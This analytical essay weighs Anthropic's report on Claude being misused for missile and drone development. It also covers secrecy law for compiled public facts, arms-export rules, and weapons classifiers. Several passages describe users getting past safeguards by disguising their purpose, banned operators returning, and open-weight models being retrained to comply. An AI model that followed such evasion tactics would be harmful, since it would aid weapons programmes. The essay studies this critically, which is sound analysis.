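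The report doesn't put a figure on speed, scale or depth for any of the weapons cases, though it includes charts under the heading "Weapons development uplift". The chart for the Yemen cell shows where in the development process the group used Claude, from setting requirements to testing. The chart for the Russian drones also uses technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that runs from basic research to proven equipment. These charts are useful for judging how serious a project was, but they measure a project's progress rather than how much Claude contributed to it. If a team reached level 4 in three months with Claude and would have needed five months without it, the uplift would be the two months saved, but the chart would show level 4 either way.

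Anthropic also described the cases more favourably in its post about simulated drone tests, published the same day, which said its investigators had found real actors "successfully using models for this kind of work". That is fair if success means getting usable code, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean a working weapon, because the only flight test in the six cases seems to have failed.

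### Only the accounts Anthropic caught

Anthropic's six cases cover only accounts that the company detected and then chose to describe. It says that these cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and that they aren't typical of misuse.

Suppose 50 groups of novices and ten groups of trained engineers try to misuse a company's model for weapons work. Most novices give up after a few sessions, so the company notices only 10 percent of their groups. The engineers keep going for months, and it notices half of theirs. The company would then know about five groups of each kind, even though engineers made up only a sixth of the total. If it published only the most impressive cases, it might leave out novices altogether. The absence of novices from the six cases is therefore weak evidence that they gain nothing.

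The filters could also have the opposite effect. In its chapter on biology, Anthropic says that people who reveal a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated, because more capable ones hide it. The most skilled weapons engineers using Claude may be among those the company hasn't found. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger, and Anthropic probably can't either.

Anthropic saw only part of the work, even for the accounts it caught, and it says its view of the Yemen programme was limited. Conversations with Claude wouldn't show what the group did in the workshop, what it learned from colleagues or suppliers, or how much of Claude's code it threw away. The people involved also had good reason to mislead Claude about what they were doing. In the jamming case, Anthropic counted the weapon systems mentioned most often, but sensibly warns that the count reflects what the user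 was interested in, not what they achieved.

Anthropic has several interests in how the public reads these cases. WDBO, an American radio station, reports that the company was planning to list its shares this autumn, and that Anthropic's report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. In the report, Anthropic also accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The company gains from looking both powerful and responsible, so it might exaggerate what its model did for a missile programme or how well it dealt with the problem.

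Some of Anthropic's disclosures are embarrassing, though. It admitted that its safeguards let through some of the Yemen cell's requests and that the cell kept useful tools after the ban. These admissions seem more believable than the disclosures that flatter the company. But Anthropic also sells its new filters for weapons work as part of a safer product, so admitting that the old ones missed some requests isn't entirely against its interest.

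Independent confirmation would help more than guessing at motives. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes like these from recovered hardware and public sources. Outsiders can examine a captured missile, but they can examine Anthropic's records only if Anthropic shares them. The dozens of news articles about the Yemen cell aren't independent confirmation, because nearly all of them rely on the same few paragraphs.

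The company could get closer to a baseline with records it already has. Its safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, so the cell presumably had to do some tasks without Claude. Claude's help would have mattered little if the cell came back the next day with a blocked task finished, and a great deal if the work stalled for a month. This comparison would be rough, because the blocked tasks weren't a random selection and the cell might have used another company's model for them.

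### What the cell could already do

How much Claude added in Yemen depends heavily on who the users were. Anthropic doesn't name them, but the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, control northern Yemen, and most of the press assumed that the cell belonged to the movement. If it did, the baseline is high. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, reports that the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away, which is farther than the cell's goal of 2,000 kilometres, and now make many of their systems inside Yemen from smuggled and imported parts.

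The remaining obstacles seem to be mostly physical, since a language model can write software for a missile's flight computer but can't supply parts such as the engine. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons back to their suppliers, has documented more than 800 missile and drone components from ships stopped in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and sees evidence of continuing supply from Iran. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says Houthi assembly still requires imported components at every level.

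AP asked outside specialists about the report. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, said the Houthis were nowhere near being able to build hypersonic missiles, regardless of what they asked Claude. The Houthis already had Iranian anti-ship missiles that could adjust their course in flight, and he thought they were probably trying to depend less on Iranian shipments. His doubts are convincing for the hypersonic glider, by far the most ambitious of the three programmes, but they apply much less to the guided rocket, which the cell had built and launched.

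Adam Baron, who studies Yemen at the think tank New America, told AP that people underestimate the Houthis' technical skill, and cited their use of Claude as one sign of it. His view doesn't imply more uplift than Ball's, though it may sound more alarmed. If the Houthis were already skilled, they could have done more without Claude, though they would also have been better at using it. A member of the movement's political bureau called it "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources to develop weapons, but he would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

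Trevithick (2026) calls the misuse described in the report a sign of what's to come in the headline of *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, an article for a defence news site. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) also expects more of it, because AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". He may well be right, but the passage he quotes is about a group that already had rockets and knew how to work on them.

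One reader replied under Schneier's post that putting flight software on a phone-class computer was a second-year undergraduate group project, and that nobody needed AI for it. The comment is unvetted and somewhat overconfident, since student rockets usually have no steering. But it does address how hard the work would be without AI, which most of the commentary doesn't. If a few students could do the same job in a term, Claude would have saved the cell about a term.

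Arms-control specialists had drawn a similar distinction before the report appeared. *Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026), a January study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, discusses nuclear weapons under the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". As far as anyone outside Anthropic can judge, the phrase also fits the six conventional cases fairly well.

The models are improving, however, which could change how much they add to public knowledge. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at optimising a drone or a missile's software (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)). Klein works for the company, but its simulated tests also suggest that the models are improving. None of the weapons cases involved Anthropic's Mythos-class models, so the cases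 may understate what people could do with the best models available now.

Some accounts have gone well beyond the evidence. El Balad's Arabic news article *تقارير* ends its account of the missile case with Anthropic's statement that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In Anthropic's original text, that statement introduces the chapter on hacking, where the whole attack can take place on computers. In October the Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Atakowali w sandałach, dziś używają AI. Sztuczna inteligencja pomogła im stworzyć rakiety*, repeated a Daily Mail story that the Houthis had learned from Claude how to build long-range missiles that correct their own course, but the Houthis already had such missiles.

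According to the same Polish article, it is unclear whether the Houthis used Claude in an attack on Riyadh's airport that killed 14 people and injured more than 300. The missiles' range and accuracy shocked the Saudis, but neither is evidence of help from an AI model, since Iranian parts and ten years of practice could explain both. Investigators would have a better chance of finding out if they recovered a flight computer from the wreckage and could compare its code with what Claude had written.

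## How law and safeguards treat compiled public knowledge

Most secrecy rules deal with one document or one fact at a time, so they work badly for synthesis. Governments had this problem long before language models. American secrecy law uses the term "compilation" for combining individually harmless items into a whole that reveals more than its parts.

*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) gives a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are secret. It is unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, should be secret.

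### When harmless pieces make a secret

The current American rule is section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), from the Information Security Oversight Office. It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole reveals an association or relationship that would qualify as secret and that the separate items don't reveal. NASA has the same rule for its own information, according to LegalFix's copy of the regulation, *§ 1203.302*.

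Officials can classify only information that the US government owns or controls, or that it produced or commissioned. So someone who reads 50 public reports at home and works out something new doesn't normally create an official secret. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because the separate law on nuclear secrets doesn't explicitly set this requirement.

Contractors and grant holders who produce something they believe should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An engineer at a defence company who used AI to combine public reports might therefore have to withhold the answer, while a hobbyist who got the same answer could post it online.

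### Should a pile of public facts ever be secret?

Quist, a classification officer at a US Department of Energy site, thought officials should almost never classify a compilation of public facts. He compared a secret to a photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If the whole picture is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, or anyone could collect the pieces and assemble them. So when a compilation of unclassified facts reveals a secret, officials probably should have classified one of those facts earlier.

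He also argued that releasing an unclassified fact does no damage, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This is unconvincing because it assumes that the damage from a compilation is the sum of the damage from each fact, which is the point in dispute. His practical argument is stronger. An adversary can make the same compilation from the same public sources, so classifying it costs money without protecting much. People also take secrecy less seriously when it covers things that obviously can't be kept secret.

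Quist made an exception for compilations to which an expert had added something. A clerk can list report titles or copy distances from road maps, but choosing the reliable figures from a larger set, or commenting on their accuracy, takes expertise. The result may deserve classification if the added information is secret or becomes secret when combined with the rest. By this standard, a model does clerical work when it lists 100 reports on an old engine and expert work when it correctly explains which of two conflicting figures to believe. Most useful synthesis is expert work, although Quist was writing about compilations made by people.

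Quist considered another exception, for compilations that take a lot of work, and rejected it. Governments do sometimes classify scientific data because an adversary would need substantial effort to reproduce it, and a Manhattan Project guideline put "substantial" at 15 person-years. But producing such data takes expertise, whereas an ordinary compilation takes only time. Quist added that the effort of collecting public facts mostly doesn't count in copyright and trade-secret law.

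AI makes that exception harder to dismiss, because the effort of compiling information may have protected a good deal of it. Anthropic argues that people and facilities are often safe from intelligence targeting because analysts' time is expensive, not because information about them is secret. In one of its tests, a person would have needed about two and a half hours just to read a typical set of simulated social media posts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. If compiling engineering reports became faster by the same factor, about 14, a job of 15 person-years would take roughly 13 months. This is only an illustration, because engineering reports are harder to reconcile than invented posts.

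It is unclear whether officials should classify collections that used to be safe because nobody had time to assemble them. Classifying a collection achieves even less than it did in 1991 if an adversary's model can rebuild it in an afternoon.

American courts have ruled both for and against the government when it tried to withhold compiled information. In 1976 a court ordered the Defense Department to release a list of unclassified report titles. The department had started to classify the list because the titles together showed where its research was heading. In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units, although an Army regulation appeared to say that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The lower court had pointed out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time.

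### An argument that fits almost anything

Lawyers call the reasoning behind such decisions the mosaic theory. It is hard to dispute that public facts can be more informative together, as two sets of them were in Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. But *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) points out that people usually use the theory to argue for something, often for keeping information from the public.

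David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, explained the problem with this theory in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* (2005), an interview about his forthcoming article. Almost any fact might become dangerous when combined with others, so the theory "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the government can say that an unknown adversary might use the fact in an unknown way. Pozen worried that agencies would use the theory when their other reasons for secrecy were weak.

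Pozen thought the worst example was a case in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings after the attacks of September 2001, without having to show that any particular hearing would reveal something dangerous. The court accepted the mosaic theory while admitting that it could not see the mosaic itself.

According to Pozen, the government had at that point lost only one freedom-of-information case in which it used the theory. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on a type of search warrant, and the court assessed the claimed danger itself and found it too weak. The government wins most national security cases whatever it argues, so its record with the theory is less striking than it sounds. Pozen still wanted judges to defer to officials who gave a plausible account of the harm, which seems a sensible standard for AI as well. Anyone who claims that a model's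 summary of old reports is dangerous should identify what the summary reveals and what somebody could do with it that they couldn't do before.

### A historian and a room full of lawyers

In 2013 Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, applied to a foundation for a grant to study government secrecy with data scientists. They planned to collect millions of declassified documents and look for patterns in what officials released and withheld. Connelly (2023) writes in *An Excerpt from Matthew Connelly’s The Declassification Engine* that the foundation hired lawyers at about $1,000 an hour to work out whether he could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

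The lawyers asked whether the project might expose covert agents or help someone build a nuclear weapon. They also asked whether algorithms could guess the words behind redactions. Connelly replied that this was outside the project's scope and that it could take years just to clean the data. The lawyer Columbia had hired argued that a prosecution could not succeed unless the team possessed classified information, and the team was using only released documents. Even a former lawyer for the National Security Agency agreed that the constitutional protection of free speech gave them a very strong defence.

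The foundation approved a one-year grant, then demanded that everyone on the team sign a permanent confidentiality agreement. Student volunteers would have needed permission from a committee of security experts to discuss the work with their own professors. Another funder, the MacArthur Foundation, supported the project despite the legal warnings, and the team went on to build what Connelly calls the world's largest database of declassified documents.

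This is one participant's account of the dispute, and it doesn't settle what the law allows. It does show that fear of compilation can restrict research without a prosecution or even a request from the government. Connelly says one eminent computer scientist broke down in tears after colleagues warned of deportation.

The project's results don't show that data analysis can expose secrets on a large scale. In WNYC Studios' *Declassification Engine*, Connelly said his team couldn't reveal every government secret and wouldn't if it could. But Nautilus' *A Computer Program That Hacks Language Exposes US Secrets* reports a concern that the possibility of such exposure could lead officials to release less.

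That would be unfortunate, because Connelly wanted to help officials release more documents. According to Columbia Magazine's *The Ghost Files*, the review backlog had reached about 360 million pages by the end of Barack Obama's first term. Connelly hoped software could pick out the few documents that needed careful reading. He complains that reviewers check 40-year-old service records page by page for bomb designs, while recipes for high explosives have accidentally ended up on the National Archives' open shelves.

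### Public information and private help

American arms-export law distinguishes between information and help. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control technical data about weapons and other listed military items. They generally exclude public-domain information, including published books, patents and material in public libraries, as well as principles that schools and universities commonly teach. A foreign student can therefore read a public NASA report on rocket stability without anyone needing an export licence.

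The same regulations also control "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design, build, test or use a listed item. As of 2025, Americans needed a license to provide such help even if it relied only on public-domain information. An American engineer could therefore sell a foreign missile designer a textbook, but would need the State Department's approval to help apply it to the missile. In 2011 the department proposed excluding help that used only public-domain data from the definition, but it did not adopt that change.

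The written law does not settle whether an AI model's answer can be a defense service, and there seems to be no court decision or published State Department ruling on it.

The case for counting it rests on what the model does for the user. If a model writes flight software for a foreign group's rocket and then diagnoses a failed test, as Claude did for the cell in Yemen, it has done much of what a consulting engineer would do. The company that runs the model is American and the user is foreign. The answer also may not be public-domain information, since a new design can be unpublished even if all its sources are in a library.

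The argument against this is that the company supplies a general tool and usually doesn't know who is asking or why. Search engines also help foreign engineers, and nobody treats their results as consulting. Criminal penalties for breaking the export rules require wilful conduct, which would be hard to prove when a model automatically answers a disguised request. But civil penalties don't require the same proof of intent, so a company couldn't rely entirely on ignorance as a defence.

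The argument for control seems strongest for sustained help with an identified weapon, and quite weak for a single answer about vibration in a thin wing. This is a judgement about the arguments, not a statement of law. If regulators treated every such answer as a service, companies would have good reason to block much ordinary engineering help.

### NASA closes its library

In March 2013 NASA took its public technical reports server offline after a congressman who oversaw its budget demanded it, amid concern about a Chinese researcher working at a NASA centre. The agency said it needed to check the site for export-controlled information. Prosecutors found no secret material on the researcher's computer equipment, and he admitted only to misusing a NASA laptop.

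The server returned in May, but many reports stayed unavailable longer while NASA reviewed them. Meanwhile, students, historians and engineers lost the easiest way to get decades of civil research, including reports on aircraft that had been in museums for years. There seems to be no good estimate of how much time they lost.

Reviewing a collection like this also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, NASA's 200,000 or so full-text documents would take a reviewer about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 person-years. Ten minutes is probably too short for a long engineering report, and far too short to check what the report might reveal when combined with the others.

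Taking a website down also doesn't remove the copies that libraries and readers already have. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency reclassify a properly released document only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. NASA was checking export controls rather than reclassifying documents, but it had the same difficulty recovering old copies.

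Withdrawing reports could even increase the uplift from AI. If a model was trained on the reports before they were withdrawn, the model stays the same, but its users can find less without it. A restriction meant to keep knowledge from foreign engineers could then make the model more valuable to them.

### Which policies mention missiles?

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, warns of losing control over knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It is guidance rather than binding law, and it doesn't set a threshold for how much a model must add to public knowledge before a developer has to act.

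The main American developers have mostly addressed conventional weapons outside their risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and when it will add safeguards. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, among other risks, but had no separate category for missiles or other conventional weapons.

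OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibits developing weapons, including conventional ones, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits designing and developing weapons. A company can ban its customers from designing a missile without committing to measure how much its model would help them do so.

In 2026, after finding such misuse, Anthropic introduced classifiers to detect and block requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. The company expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual-use, but thinks it is better to start with imperfect classifiers and improve them.

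### Guessing what an engineer wants

A classifier can fairly easily recognise a request that mentions a warhead. The purpose of a request to estimate a drone's position from noisy sensors is much harder to recognise, because a crop-spraying company and a weapons developer might both send it. Anthropic investigated the Moscow purchasing manager and found that each request looked "individually mundane". Of the nine accounts it linked to the Russian drone freelancers, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work.

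What users say about themselves doesn't solve the problem. The person working on the Chinese anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, and an honest student may not think to mention that a rocket is for a university competition.

Anthropic similarly concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use biology work, so it can't allow all the beneficial uses while preventing all the harmful ones. The company wants to combine filters with checks on accounts and institutions, and to offer the most sensitive abilities only to trusted users. In aerospace, this approach would suit an established manufacturer with a compliance department better than hobbyists, small firms, or engineers in countries where a provider can't easily check credentials.

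Filters can still be somewhat effective. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, they kept a researcher working on bird flu from using the stronger models for high-risk work, and Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave the researcher only limited help. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it gives no comparable case for the new weapons classifiers.

The number of legitimate conversations a classifier blocks for each illegal one it catches depends heavily on how rare misuse is. In an invented example, a provider handles a million engineering conversations, of which 100 involve illegal weapons work. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would stop 90 illegal conversations and 9,999 legitimate ones.

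| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate engineering | 9,999 | 989,901 |

More than 99 percent of the blocked conversations are legitimate, even though the classifier seems accurate. If each wrongly blocked engineer loses half an hour, the total is about 5,000 hours, or two and a half person-years. The provider could cut the false alarms to about 1,000 by making the classifier ten times less likely to block innocent work, but the classifier would then probably miss more of the weapons work. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the error rates needed to do this calculation for the real classifiers.

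Besides losing time, a student who can't get help with a recovery parachute may launch with a fault that the model would have caught. Other engineers may switch to a less restricted model, where their original provider can no longer see misuse or learn from it.

### Models that nobody supervises

These safeguards work only when requests pass through the provider's computers, which isn't true of open-weight models. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse weapons requests before releasing it, but users can retrain it to comply, and they don't need an account that the developer could ban.

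Bans have limits even for closed models. Anthropic removed the operator of a platform that gave biology researchers unauthorised access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models that Chinese competitors have trained on Claude's answers. This is plausible, because a developer who copies those answers doesn't also copy a filter that runs alongside Claude.

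Some analysts have proposed export controls or licences for open-weight models. CSIS asks whether these measures would resemble controls on nuclear exports or the restrictions that governments placed on public-key cryptography during the Cold War and later dropped. Public-key cryptography now protects online banking. CSIS also asks whether Chinese models would replace American ones. That was less hypothetical by 2026, because the strongest open-weight models in the engineering and drone tests came from Chinese developers, whom American release rules wouldn't necessarily bind.

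Anthropic has called for research into safeguards that would work on open-weight models, but such safeguards would add little protection to copies people have already downloaded.
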